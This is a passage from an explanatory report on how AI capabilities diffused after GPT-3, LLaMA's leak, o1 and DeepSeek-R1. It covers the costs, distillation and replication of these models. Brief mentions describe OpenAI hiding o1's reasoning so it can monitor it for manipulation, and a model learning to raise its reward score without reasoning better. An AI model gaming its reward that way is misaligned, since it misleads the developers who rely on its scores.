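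To reach that figure, he first estimated how much earlier GPT-3 appeared than expected. Based on the trend in training compute, a model of its size was due about 25 months later. The gap shrank to 2 months once he allowed for the most expensive models always running ahead of the trend. A researcher at an AI safety laboratory thought GPT-3 had pushed others forward by about a year. A weighted average gave 11 months. He then lowered it to six, partly because Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, told him that GPT-3 was impressive engineering but no great surprise. The weights are subjective, and the low end of the interval is close to no effect.

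He also could not tell what had caused the speed-up. DeepMind and Google might have heard about GPT-3 from people at OpenAI before publication, read the paper, or reacted to the excitement afterwards, and Irving's remark was consistent with all three. The paper itself attracted little attention. OpenAI delayed it, wrote it to avoid hype and published it without the usual blog post. Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1 to 2% of their later peak until 11 July, then rose sharply as people with API access posted examples on Twitter. The most popular showed the model writing working code. DeepMind trained Gopher in November and December, late enough for any of the three possible causes to have had an effect.

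The argument therefore holds only in a narrower form. Evidence that scale works was probably more useful to DeepMind and Google than GPT-3's weights would have been, but a public demonstration could have provided that evidence without a paper. The weights mattered more to researchers with little compute. EleutherAI had the paper from the start and still couldn't match GPT-3, while hundreds of people could study a similar model as soon as Meta shared one.

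### When withholding weights works

Rethink Priorities concludes that GPT-3's capabilities spread slowly because training was very expensive and, at the same time, nobody published the weights of a comparable model. If training becomes cheap, withholding weights achieves much less, and a developer that wants to slow others down has to keep its methods secret.

The evidence fits fairly well with the idea that published methods spread faster when training costs less. Two students matched GPT-2 in six months, at about $50,000 a training run, while Meta took about two years to approach GPT-3, which used a hundred times the compute. Stable Diffusion, a downloadable rival to OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2, came out less than five months after it. Its training cost about $600,000, according to The Decoder's *Training cost for Stable Diffusion was just $600,000*. But cost wasn't the only difference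 between these cases. OpenAI had released code and the weights of smaller versions for GPT-2, but neither for GPT-3. The GPT-3 API also met many people's needs, so they had less reason to rebuild the model than the students had to rebuild GPT-2.

Less evidence supports the advice about secrecy. The developers in all nine of Cottier's case studies published their architectures and training settings, so he had no secret method to compare them with. His estimates suggest that the effect of secrecy depends on what a developer hides. He estimates that a copier would have spent somewhat more on compute without GPT-3's settings, and three times as much without anything like the Chinchilla scaling laws.

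The cost barrier also falls over time, as it did for GPT-2. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) call the resulting growth in the number of capable actors an "access effect". In late 2022 Cottier estimated that the final training run for a GPT-3 equivalent, using the Chinchilla scaling laws, would cost about $290,000 on a developer's own chips or $960,000 on rented ones. He expected about 20 more organisations to build GPT-3-like models by August 2024, and thought the number would be nearer 100 if skilled engineers were not so scarce.

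## LLaMA (2023): leaked weights fine-tuned on the answers of OpenAI's models

LLaMA is a family of language models that Meta released to approved researchers in February 2023. Within five weeks, two academic teams had turned it into chatbots that seemed to rival OpenAI's, each for less than $600. Both teams combined two routes by fine-tuning Meta's weights on answers that OpenAI's models had written. Other teams spent the same spring rebuilding LLaMA from its paper, which allows a fairly direct comparison with the third route, published methods.

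### Meta's release and the leak

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February in four sizes, with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. Anyone could read the paper, but people who wanted the weights had to apply. According to Meta AI's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), the company considered applications from universities, governments, civil society groups and industry laboratories case by case. The licence prohibited commercial use.

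Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023), in *LLaMA*, report that the 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks, with less than a tenth as many parameters, and could run on a single V100 chip. They trained it on a trillion tokens, which takes

6 × 13 billion × 1 trillion ≈ 7.8 × 10²² operations,

or a quarter of GPT-3's total. Cottier had calculated in 2022 that a model of about this size could match GPT-3 with a third of its compute, so his estimate was slightly cautious. Touvron and colleagues deliberately trained their small models for longer than the Chinchilla scaling laws recommend, because a smaller model costs less to run afterwards. The 7-billion-parameter version was still improving after a trillion tokens.

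Meta also used published methods. LLaMA's three main changes to the standard transformer came from GPT-3, Google's PaLM and EleutherAI's GPT-Neo, and all its training data came from public sources. But few others had as many chips as Meta, which trained the largest LLaMA on 2,048 A100s for about 21 days. By the LLaMA paper's estimates, the whole project used 3.4 times as much electricity as the four final training runs. Rethink Priorities estimated a similar ratio, fourfold, for the cost of GPT-3.

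On 3 March, a week after Meta announced LLaMA, somebody posted the weights on the forum 4chan as a torrent, which lets people download a file from one another, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. Guzman (2023) reports in *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate* that Meta said it would continue with open research despite the leak.

Hobbyists soon got the smallest model running on very cheap hardware, without having to train anything. A free program called llama.cpp could run a version that stored each weight in 4 bits instead of the usual 16, which cut the memory needed from about 13 gigabytes to under 4. Willison reports in *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development* that a developer ran the model on a Raspberry Pi, a tiny hobby computer, on 11 March, at ten seconds per token. Another ran it on a Pixel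 6 phone on 13 March, at 26 seconds per token, and by 14 March an older phone needed only one second per token.

In June, US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Meta that it should have known the weights would spread. In their letter, included in *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2023), they asked how many researchers Meta had approved and how it had vetted them. They also complained that LLaMA would write a note in which a fraudster poses as someone's son and asks for money, which ChatGPT refused to do. They acknowledged that access to a full model allows research that is difficult with a closed system.

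### Alpaca and Vicuna

LLaMA was a base model and often failed to follow instructions. *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) describes two obstacles to building an instruction-following model on a university budget: getting a strong base model and getting good examples to fine-tune it on. Meta had just removed the first obstacle with LLaMA. The Stanford team got the examples from text-davinci-003, a model OpenAI sold access to through its API.

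The team started with 175 pairs of instructions and answers that people had written for an earlier project, Self-Instruct. It prompted text-davinci-003 with some of these to write more instructions in the same style, and collected the model's answers to them. This produced 52,000 examples for less than $500. Fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on them took three hours on eight A100 chips and cost less than $100. The team announced the result, Alpaca, on 13 March, 17 days after Meta announced LLaMA and ten days after the leak.

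Five student authors then compared answers from Alpaca and text-davinci-003 without knowing which model had written them. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89. The result surprised Taori and colleagues, who warned that the test was limited in scale and variety. They also found that Alpaca made up facts more often than text-davinci-003. For example, it gave the capital of Tanzania as Dar es Salaam, which stopped being the capital in 1974.

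There was already good reason to doubt that the two models were equally capable. Touvron and colleagues report that the base model Stanford used scored 35.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects on which guessing scores about 25%. They give a score of 77.4% for code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model from the same generation as text-davinci-003. Three hours of fine-tuning were unlikely to have closed that 42-point gap.

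Vicuna followed on 30 March. Its developers, LMSYS, a group with members at Berkeley, Stanford and three other universities, trained it on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had posted on the website ShareGPT, so they did not have to buy answers from OpenAI. They adapted Alpaca's training code to handle conversations with several turns and quadrupled the maximum length of the training text. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) puts the cost of training the 13-billion-parameter version at about $300, for a day on eight A100s. It would have been around $1,000 without spot instances, which are spare cloud machines rented cheaply because the provider can take them back at any time.

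LMSYS used GPT-4 to help write 80 questions in eight categories, and then to compare pairs of answers and score each answer out of ten. Vicuna scored 638 in total, 92% of ChatGPT's 693, and GPT-4 rated Vicuna's answer as equal or better on 45% of the questions. In a footnote to its headline claim that Vicuna had 90% of ChatGPT's quality, LMSYS called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific".

| | Alpaca | Vicuna |
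|---|---|---|
| Announced | 13 March 2023 | 30 March 2023 |
| Main base model | LLaMA, 7 billion parameters | LLaMA, 13 billion parameters |
| Training examples | 52,000 instructions with answers | About 70,000 conversations |
| Source of the answers | text-davinci-003, through OpenAI's API | ChatGPT, through users' posts on ShareGPT |
| Cost | Under $500 for data, under $100 for training | About $300 for training |
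| Evaluation | Blind comparison by five of the authors | GPT-4's scores on 80 questions |
| Result | 90 wins and 89 losses against text-davinci-003 | 92% of ChatGPT's total score |

The 92% is less impressive given how well the untuned LLaMA scored, even though it often ignored the question. In a separate comparison it scored 513 against Vicuna's 694, and multiplying the two ratios gives it about 68% of ChatGPT's score. These scores are only a rough guide, because Vicuna's total ranged from 638 to 704 depending on which model GPT-4 was comparing it with.

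### What the weights and the answers each saved

Stanford's fine-tuning took 24 chip-hours. Meta's final training run for the same base model took 82,432, about 3,400 times as many. At $4 per chip-hour, roughly what Stanford paid, Meta's run would have cost about $330,000, not counting experiments or failed runs. No student project could have paid that, but Stanford avoided the expense by starting from Meta's weights.

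OpenAI's answers saved less money, but still a lot for a university group. If a person earning $15 an hour needed five minutes to write an instruction and a good answer, 52,000 examples would take about 4,300 hours and cost $65,000. That speed is optimistic, since many of ChatGPT's longer answers would take a person much more than five minutes to write.

OpenAI's answers also had free substitutes, at least for some purposes. Touvron and colleagues briefly fine-tuned the largest LLaMA on instruction data, using a method that Google researchers had published, and its MMLU score rose from 63.4% to 68.9%. The RedPajama project, which reconstructed LLaMA's training data, later fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on public collections of language tasks. It beat the untuned LLaMA of the same size on a broad set of tests. A model probably learns less about holding a conversation from such collections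 than from ChatGPT's answers, but these results show that a good base model was harder to replace than the answers of a particular model.

Alpaca would probably have appeared in March even without the leak. University researchers could apply to Meta for the weights, and the Stanford team asked the company for guidance before releasing any fine-tuned weights. The leak most helped people whom Meta would not have approved or who would not have bothered to apply, such as the hobbyists with Raspberry Pis.

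Taori and colleagues published their recipe and data immediately. They reasoned that the recipe showed what was feasible and was so simple that also releasing the data, code and weights would add little risk. This is right for anyone who already had LLaMA, but the recipe was almost useless without a comparable base model.

Neither team could offer its chatbot as a commercial product, partly because of Meta's licence. OpenAI's terms also prohibited customers from using its models' answers to develop competitors. That ban did not stop academics from publishing, and Vicuna's developers took their data from a third party's website. But the legal risk made it hard for a company to build a business on either model, which gave people a reason to rebuild LLaMA even though they could download it.

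### Rebuilding LLaMA from its paper

Reproducing LLaMA from its published method took longer. Together AI, a cloud computing company, and several academic partners released the RedPajama dataset, with about 1.2 trillion tokens, on 17 April (Willison, 2023). Xinyang Geng and Hao Liu at Berkeley used it to train OpenLLaMA, following the architecture and settings in Meta's paper. They released an early version at the start of May, then had to start again because their tokenizer was deleting line breaks. OpenLM Research's *OpenLLaMA* (2023) dates the finished 7-billion-parameter model to 7 June, 103 days after Meta's announcement, and the 13-billion-parameter model to 15 June. On a set of standard tests, the smaller model averaged 0.55 and the larger 0.57, the same as the LLaMA models of those sizes. Anyone could use the OpenLLaMA models commercially, but the models could not write code properly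 because the new tokenizer merged consecutive spaces. In July, a version with different training data fixed this for the 7-billion-parameter size.

The RedPajama team had to guess much of how Meta prepared LLaMA's training data. *RedPajama* (Weber, Fu and colleagues, 2024) explains that Meta's paper describes each of seven data sources in about a paragraph. For the largest source, web pages from the public archive Common Crawl, Meta's paper does not specify which five snapshots were used. It also gives little detail about the classifier that Meta trained to keep pages resembling those that Wikipedia cites. The team picked its own snapshots, collected 300,000 pages that Wikipedia cites, trained a new classifier on them, and set the cut-off so that the filtered data was about as large as Meta's. It also included Books3, a collection of books that Meta had used, but later removed it because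 of copyright problems.

These gaps seem not to have mattered much. The RedPajama team's own 7-billion-parameter model finished 4.1 points behind LLaMA on HELM, a suite of tests from Stanford. Weber and colleagues attribute this partly to differences in the data and partly to their chips, 3,072 V100s on a government supercomputer. The V100s could not use the number format that modern training recipes rely on, so the team had to make smaller adjustments to the weights at each step. OpenLLaMA used the RedPajama data with Meta's own settings on newer chips, and it did not trail LLaMA on average. This suggests that the hardware was the main problem, although the two projects reported different tests and their architectures may have differed too. Together AI's *RedPajama training progress at 440 billion tokens* (2023), an April update on the V100 run, describes the model as using the design of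 an EleutherAI model.

Meta's weights helped people reproduce LLaMA. Together AI chose LLaMA as its target partly because anyone could compare a new model with the original. Geng and Liu ran their reproduction and the original through the same tests. Without the weights, they would have had to rely on Meta's published scores for the original, which differed slightly from their own measurements.

OpenLLaMA took six times as long as Alpaca and required thousands of times as much computing. At the speed its developers report, training the 7-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens takes about 126,000 chip-hours. Google supplied free TPUs, as it had for the GPT-2 replications, and Stability AI supplied the computing for the larger version. The developers gained experience of training a base model, and the result was not restricted by Meta's licence. They would still have needed to fine-tune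 it to get a chatbot like Alpaca.

### Testing imitation at Berkeley

Alpaca and Vicuna persuaded many people in the industry that closed models would soon have no advantage. If anyone could copy a model's abilities by fine-tuning on its answers, spending heavily on a better one made little sense. In May 2023, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this idea in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They were unlikely to be hostile to open models, since several of them had just built Koala, another chatbot of this kind, and two, Geng and Liu, were also training OpenLLaMA.

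They fine-tuned three base models: GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters, and LLaMA with 7 and 13 billion. Their main dataset contained ChatGPT's answers to a wide range of requests: about 50,000 conversations from ShareGPT, 27,000 answers from a public research dataset and 10,000 exchanges from chat servers. They trained on subsets of 0.3 million to 150 million tokens to see how adding more data affected the same base model.

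They also built a much narrower dataset modeled on Natural Questions, a benchmark of short factual questions on Wikipedia topics, such as who sang a particular song. They gave ChatGPT a handful of real examples at a time and asked it to write similar questions with answers, until they had 6,000.

About 70 crowd workers compared ChatGPT's answers to 255 new requests with those of an imitation model, without knowing which model had written which. They rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. Ratings levelled off quickly as the researchers added training data but rose with the size of the base model.

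The benchmarks gave a very different picture. With the broad dataset, the imitation models did no better than their base models on MMLU, on Natural Questions or on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs. In some cases they did worse, and more data did not help. These are the scores on Natural Questions, where ChatGPT got 31% right:

| Fine-tuning data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 20% |
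| Broad collection of ChatGPT's answers | 10% | 15% |
| 6,000 questions and answers in the benchmark's style | 22% | 27% |

Fine-tuning on the 6,000 narrow examples closed 7 of the 11 points between the larger LLaMA and ChatGPT. Fine-tuning on the broad collection, which had many times more text, widened the gap by 5 points. So training on model outputs worked quite well for copying one specified task and badly for copying ChatGPT's knowledge as a whole.

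Some of this probably reflects the format of the answers. The benchmark counts an answer as right only if it exactly matches an accepted one, so a model trained to reply in full sentences can lose marks even when its reply contains the correct fact. Gudibande and colleagues suspect that the mismatch between conversational training data and short-answer tests caused some of the declines. Answer format may also have inflated the gains from the narrow dataset. Six thousand questions can't cover many of the facts in the test, so the training may mainly have taught the models to give short answers using facts they had already learned.

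### Why the raters were impressed

Imitation models learn the teacher's style very quickly. Gudibande and colleagues measured this by comparing their models' answers with ChatGPT's answers to the same requests. They also compared two ChatGPT answers to the same request, which gives a rough ceiling on similarity because ChatGPT's answers vary.

| Similarity to ChatGPT's answers | LLaMA, no fine-tuning | After 20 million tokens | After 150 million tokens | A second ChatGPT answer |
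|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Writes in an authoritative tone | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| Correlation in length | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

After training on 150 million tokens, the imitation model was almost indistinguishable from ChatGPT on these measures. A crowd worker who didn't know the subject and had little time to check saw a confident, well-organised answer and couldn't easily find the errors.

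In one example from the paper, ChatGPT and the imitation model were asked how one family of reinforcement learning algorithms improves on another. Both answers had an introduction, a list of differences and a summary, and both would look equally expert to someone who had never studied the algorithms. ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct, but the imitation model's was completely wrong.

The choice of questions also favoured the imitators. The researchers removed requests about code and requests in other languages because crowd workers could not judge them reliably. This was sensible, but it removed some of the questions on which errors are easiest to prove. So the 70% shows what ordinary readers preferred on general requests, and is weak evidence of how the models handle difficult work.

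When GPT-4 was the judge, its ratings followed the same pattern as the crowd workers', though they favored ChatGPT somewhat more strongly. That casts doubt on Vicuna's 92%, which also came from GPT-4's ratings. LMSYS had already noticed that GPT-4 was poor at judging mathematics and code, and that Vicuna was weak at mathematics and reasoning.

Copying ChatGPT's style still had benefits. The imitation models followed instructions far better than their base models, and they learned to refuse harmful requests as ChatGPT did. On a test using prompts likely to elicit abusive text, their output became less toxic as the researchers added imitation data. So fine-tuning on OpenAI's answers gave the models some of the safeguards that the senators had found missing in LLaMA.

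### Why a larger base model helped more than more answers

Gudibande and colleagues explain the results by arguing that a model learns most of its facts and skills in base training, and that fine-tuning on a small dataset mostly changes how it uses them. The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA had trained on a trillion tokens, nearly 7,000 times as many as the largest imitation dataset. A conversation about tax law can teach the model the tone of a good answer on the subject, but it covers only a tiny part of the law.

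Training on a stronger model's answers can even do harm. Suppose ChatGPT correctly names the author of an obscure book that the student model's earlier training data did not cover. The student cannot infer the name, so repeated training on such examples rewards it for producing a plausible name whenever asked. John Schulman of OpenAI and others had made this argument, and Gudibande and colleagues cite it as a reason to avoid teaching a model new facts during fine-tuning. They did not test it separately, but it fits the confident errors they observed.

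A larger base model has learned more before fine-tuning, so the same fine-tuning can draw out more. Accuracy on the benchmarks rose steadily from the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 to the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, while extra imitation data left it flat or lowered it. The researchers treat size as a stand-in for the quality of the base model, but LLaMA also had far more training text than GPT-2 and a newer design. Comparing the two LLaMA models isolates the effect of size better, because both trained on a trillion tokens from the same mix of sources. On Natural Questions, the larger one scored 3 points higher before fine-tuning and 5 points higher after it, on either dataset.

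Gudibande and colleagues concluded that open developers should focus on better base models. For a company deciding what to protect, this implies that a large lead in base training is hard to copy through an API. A company that fine-tunes another developer's base model on its own private examples is much more exposed, because a rival can start from the same base and collect the fine-tuned model's answers. The same reasoning explains why Meta's release was so important in 2023. Copiers could already get ChatGPT's answers in 2022, but the base models they could download then were much worse.

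### Orca and the case for richer answers

The paper's title was stronger than its evidence. Gudibande and colleagues tried only simple ways of collecting answers, and trained their models only to reproduce them. They noted that imitators might choose their questions more cleverly, or use the stronger model to score the imitating model's own answers. They also thought an enormous and more varied dataset might work, but doubted that it was feasible. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2024), the conference version, is a little milder. It concludes that imitation is useful for teaching models to follow instructions and avoid toxic output, but that adding more of the same data cannot close the gap in capability.

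Microsoft researchers gave the best-known reply in June 2023 with Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model built on LLaMA. They argued that earlier copies had been trained on answers with too little explanation. A model trained only on the answer "Tuesday" to a puzzle can learn little except to say "Tuesday" in similar cases. An explanation also gives it every intermediate step to predict, and some of those steps will be useful in other puzzles. The researchers therefore asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 to explain their answers, often step by step, and trained Orca on the explanations. They reported that Orca did far better than Vicuna on difficult reasoning tasks and roughly matched ChatGPT on one well-known set of them.

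Orca is weaker evidence against the Berkeley results than it might seem. The Microsoft team used millions of examples, many times more than Gudibande and colleagues had, so the amount and variety of data may explain part of the gain. Reasoning also differs from factual knowledge, because a student model can apply a method to questions it has never seen, while a fact such as a singer's name helps with only one. It is quite possible that explanations transfer a lot of reasoning to a small model but hardly any facts.

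Both sides used 2023's models, and neither had teacher models that wrote out long reasoning before answering. In 2025, DeepSeek trained smaller models on R1's reasoning traces, and they improved far more in mathematics and programming than the Berkeley experiments would have suggested, though their base models were much stronger than LLaMA.

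## OpenAI's o1 (2024): a reasoning model matched without its method or weights

OpenAI announced o1, the first prominent reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. It published neither the weights nor a paper on the method, and it hid most of the model's reasoning from users. Even so, two rivals matched o1 on a well-known mathematics test within about four months. The case is a good test of how far a developer can get when it knows little more than that something is possible.

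### What OpenAI disclosed and what it hid

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) presents its main finding in two charts. One shows the model's accuracy rising with more reinforcement learning, and the other shows it rising as the model reasoned for longer before answering. Both charts plot compute on a logarithmic scale, so each further gain takes several times as much compute as the last.

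The test in both charts is the AIME, a hard exam for strong American high-school students. Every answer is a whole number, so a program can easily check it. With one attempt per problem, o1 solved 74.4% of the 2024 problems, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that does not reason at length before answering. Customers could immediately use an early version, o1-preview, which solved 44.6%.

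OpenAI did not disclose the algorithm, the training problems or how it rewarded the model. Users saw the model's own summary of its reasoning. But OpenAI published the full reasoning for a handful of example problems, and outsiders studied these closely.

OpenAI said it had weighed user experience, competitive advantage and the possibility of monitoring the model's reasoning when it decided to hide that reasoning from users. Monitoring for signs of manipulation, for example, works only if the model can write freely, so OpenAI did not want to train the reasoning to follow its content rules, and it did not want to show users reasoning that might break them. In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison took "competitive advantage" to mean stopping others from training on the reasoning. Monitoring is a reasonable argument for hiding the reasoning, but not for hiding the algorithm.

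### Five rivals in five months

| Model | Developer | Date | Days after o1's announcement | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Lite-Preview | DeepSeek | 20 November 2024 | 69 | 52.5% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Alibaba | 27 November 2024 | 76 | 50.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Google | 19 December 2024, updated 21 January 2025 | 98 (update: 131) | 73.3% (update) |
| Kimi k1.5 | Moonshot | 20 January 2025 | 130 | 77.5% |
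| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 20 January 2025 | 130 | 79.8% |

In November, DeepSeek (2024) reported that, by its own scores, R1-Lite-Preview matched o1-preview on two mathematics tests. Unlike OpenAI, DeepSeek showed users the model's reasoning. *Reasoning Revealed* reports that the model was behind o1-preview on graduate-level science, practical coding and logic puzzles. In *DeepSeek beats o1-preview on math, ties on coding; will release weights*, an early user also found it as good as o1-preview at competition mathematics but noticeably worse at other things.

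Alibaba's model was a 20-gigabyte download under an open licence, and Willison (2024), in *QwQ*, called it "clearly inspired by" o1. Google's first version came three weeks later (SiliconANGLE, *Google debuts reasoning-optimized Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking Experimental model*, 2024). The score in the table is for the January update (9to5Google, 2025).

R1's score is higher than the 74.4% that OpenAI reported for o1 in September, but the AIME has only 30 problems a year and the 2024 ones had been public for months. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, on which o1 scores 141, R1 139 and the updated Flash Thinking 134. On one of the mathematics tests Epoch lists, o1 scored 73%, Flash Thinking 58% and R1 53%. Overall, R1 was close to o1 and probably somewhat behind it.

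The 130-day figure can understate or overstate OpenAI's lead. OpenAI must have finished training o1-preview before September, so its real lead was longer. But Epoch dates the version of o1 in its index to 17 December, just 34 days before R1's weights came out. By the time R1's weights came out, OpenAI had also announced a stronger model, o3, which was not yet generally available.

### What a rival gains from knowing that something works

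A laboratory has many more ideas than it can afford to test at full scale. Suppose that one idea would cost $10 million to try and be worth $50 million if it worked. If the managers think it has a 10% chance, the expected return is $5 million and they should turn it down. Once a competitor has shown that it works, they might put their own chances at 80%, which makes the expected return $40 million and the idea clearly worth trying, even though they have learned nothing about how to do it.

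The same knowledge changes how a team responds to failure. Before o1, researchers whose model stopped improving after a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning could reasonably have concluded that the approach had reached its limit. OpenAI's charts suggested that the fault was more likely in their own set-up, and that more compute would improve the model once they fixed it.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners managed soon after the first had done it. Its other example is AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, which a small academic team nearly reproduced within seven months, with limited public information. Epoch doubts that such effects can make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute. Even a lab that understood a rival's method on the day of release would need perhaps three months to train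 its own model, and the rival would keep improving meanwhile.

### Tree search and step-by-step rewards

OpenAI had said publicly that reinforcement learning worked but not what it rewarded. Many outsiders wrongly guessed that o1 used a process reward model, a second model that scores each step of the reasoning. The guess was reasonable, because a single score after thousands of tokens provides little information about where the reasoning went wrong, while a process reward model can catch an arithmetic slip where it happens. OpenAI researchers had also published an influential paper on the technique.

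The other popular guess was tree search, in which the system writes several possible next steps, scores them, continues from the most promising and goes back when a line of reasoning fails, much as a chess program does. Synthesis AI's *Large Reasoning Models* describes several projects built on these ideas, including o1-Coder, which used both. *Scaling of Search and Learning*, a long roadmap for reproducing o1 published in December 2024, treated search and reward design as central.

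OpenAI's announcement may have encouraged the belief that scoring and search were the key to o1. It reported that o1's AIME score rose to 93% when OpenAI generated 1,000 answers to each problem and ranked them with "a learned scoring function". The ranking was an extra step applied to finished answers, but a reader looking for clues could easily have mistaken it for part of how o1 itself worked.

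DeepSeek tried both techniques early in R1's development and dropped them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts that DeepSeek's researchers found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether a step was right. A model could also learn to score higher without reasoning any better. In tree search, the model that guided the search was too difficult to train.

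R1 shows that neither technique was necessary, since DeepSeek rewarded it mainly for correct final answers, though OpenAI has never published enough to establish whether o1 used them. The detours cannot have delayed DeepSeek much, since it had a preview running after ten weeks. They delayed smaller groups more, because a university team could not run several large experiments in parallel and keep the one that worked. Replication efforts were already moving away from explicit search by January 2025, when Interconnects published *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* (2025). The article describes the field as having relied until then on "potentially misleading blog posts".

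### The O1 Replication Journey

A group based at Shanghai Jiao Tong University documented its attempt to replicate o1 as the work went along. Its first report, *O1 Replication Journey* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2024), began with OpenAI's eight published examples of reasoning. The group counted words such as "wait" and "alternatively" and concluded that o1 had learned to notice mistakes and go back. It therefore wanted training examples that included wrong turns and corrections.

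The team considered four ways of making such examples: tree search, a loop in which a model proposes and criticises steps, a debate between two models, and people writing down everything they think while solving a problem. Their main experiments used tree search. With three continuations at each step, a tree ten steps deep has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, steps in its last layer alone, so they used a reward model to discard bad branches. The team then turned each tree into one long solution that included the errors.

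Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on 327 of these solutions raised its score on a set of competition problems to 47.0%, compared with 38.6% after fine-tuning on 327 solutions with the errors left out. A second version of the model gained 8 points in the same comparison. Keeping the errors in helped, but o1-preview scored 85.5% on the broader benchmark from which the problems came. The replication also relied on OpenAI's own models. The best judge of individual steps was o1-mini, a smaller OpenAI reasoning model, and GPT-4o rewrote the finished solutions to make them flow.

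Six weeks later the group reported a much simpler approach in the second part of *O1 Replication Journey* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2024). The team collected difficult problems with numerical answers and prompted o1 to write long solutions. Because OpenAI hid the raw reasoning, the prompts had to get the model to expand on its summary. The team first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-72B, Alibaba's open-weight mathematics model, on ordinary solutions that GPT-4o-mini had made longer and more detailed. It then fine-tuned the model again on tens of thousands of solutions from o1.

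| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH500 (competition problems) |
|---|---|---|
| The group's distilled model | 13 of 30 | 87.2% |
| o1-preview | 12 of 30 | 85.5% |
| o1-mini | 21 of 30 | 90.0% |

The group claims in the paper's subtitle to have surpassed o1-preview, which on the AIME means solving one more problem. The more relevant comparison is with o1-mini, the teacher, which solved eight more problems than the student. As *Scaling of Search and Learning* points out, o1-mini also beats o1-preview, so beating o1-preview does not mean that the student overtook its teacher. Huang and colleagues also omit the base model's own score from the comparison, so it is unclear how much of the result came from o1's solutions and how much from a strong base.

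The two reports show that one team, with the same goal, got much further in six weeks by copying than it had in its first month of trying to work out the method. They are not a fair comparison of distillation and search, because the second report used a base model ten times larger and far more examples.

The group also fine-tuned a general-purpose model on about 5,000 of the mathematics solutions and their Chinese translations. Experts then rated its answers to planning questions more highly, and it was a little better at rejecting false assumptions in questions. Its factual accuracy did not improve, and on one Chinese test it fell from 69% to 63%. Its answers sometimes included fake search-engine queries with invented results. In 2023, the Berkeley researchers who fine-tuned LLaMA on ChatGPT's answers had similarly found that copying changed the model's style of answering much more than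 its knowledge.

Huang and colleagues were uneasy about their success. They warned that a distilled model cannot surpass the model it learned from, that laboratories that rely on copying will fall further behind those that don't, and that young researchers will learn to write prompts instead of solving problems from first principles. They also suspected that many groups were distilling o1 without admitting it. To encourage openness, they scored seven replication efforts for transparency, out of 100. Their own second report scored 79, R1-Lite-Preview scored 20, and Skywork o1, from the Chinese company Kunlun, scored zero. A low score shows that a developer disclosed little, but it doesn't prove that the developer copied o1.

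The warning about a ceiling is right for a team that only fine-tunes on a teacher's answers. If the team then uses reinforcement learning, its model can surpass the teacher because it learns from its own successes. The group's advice on what to do instead has held up less well. It thought o1's real breakthrough probably lay partly in search and urged laboratories to invest in search algorithms, but two months later DeepSeek published a method that did not use them.

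### Why the rivals were so fast

Earlier published work probably explains most of DeepSeek's speed. In February 2024, seven months before OpenAI announced o1, the company had described GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm it later used for R1. A team starting from nothing in September could hardly have put a competitive model online in 69 days. Other ideas DeepSeek used were older. In 2022, Google researchers had shown that language models solve more problems when they write out intermediate steps. Interconnects describes the first two stages of R1's training as scaled-up versions of ideas that people had already discussed at length.

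But that work had been public all year, and the rival models arrived only after o1. Five in 131 days is hard to explain without the announcement. Some might have arrived then anyway, since several companies had the same literature and were probably working towards the same goal. Cottier estimated that knowing about GPT-3 sped up Google and DeepMind by six months, with a wide margin of error. A speedup of a few months seems plausible for o1 too, though it was probably smaller for DeepSeek than for companies that had done less reinforcement learning.

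Staff movement is the explanation with the least evidence. Epoch AI lists gossip and job changes among the ways knowledge leaves a leading laboratory, and there were rumours about o1's training before R1 came out. However, Epoch also notes that most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. DeepSeek's failed experiments with tree search would also be odd if somebody from OpenAI had told DeepSeek how o1 was trained, unless OpenAI had used tree search too.

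Access to o1's outputs helped the Shanghai group, which had a small budget and wanted a result in one subject. It is a weaker explanation for R1. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of training on its models' outputs, but DeepSeek trained one version, R1-Zero, without fine-tuning on worked examples, and it still scored 77.9% on the AIME. Earlier OpenAI models may have helped indirectly. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that the web pages used to train R1's base model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, though it says DeepSeek did not add any on purpose in the final phase of base training.

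## DeepSeek-R1's paper (2025): its reinforcement learning reproduced by others

DeepSeek published its R1 paper in January 2025, together with the weights. The paper explained how R1-Zero had learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone. Outsiders had a small reproduction online four days after the release, and within two months another team had beaten DeepSeek's result on a mid-sized model. But nearly all who copied the method started from base models that Alibaba had already trained and released for free, so they could skip the most expensive stage of training.

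### How R1-Zero learned

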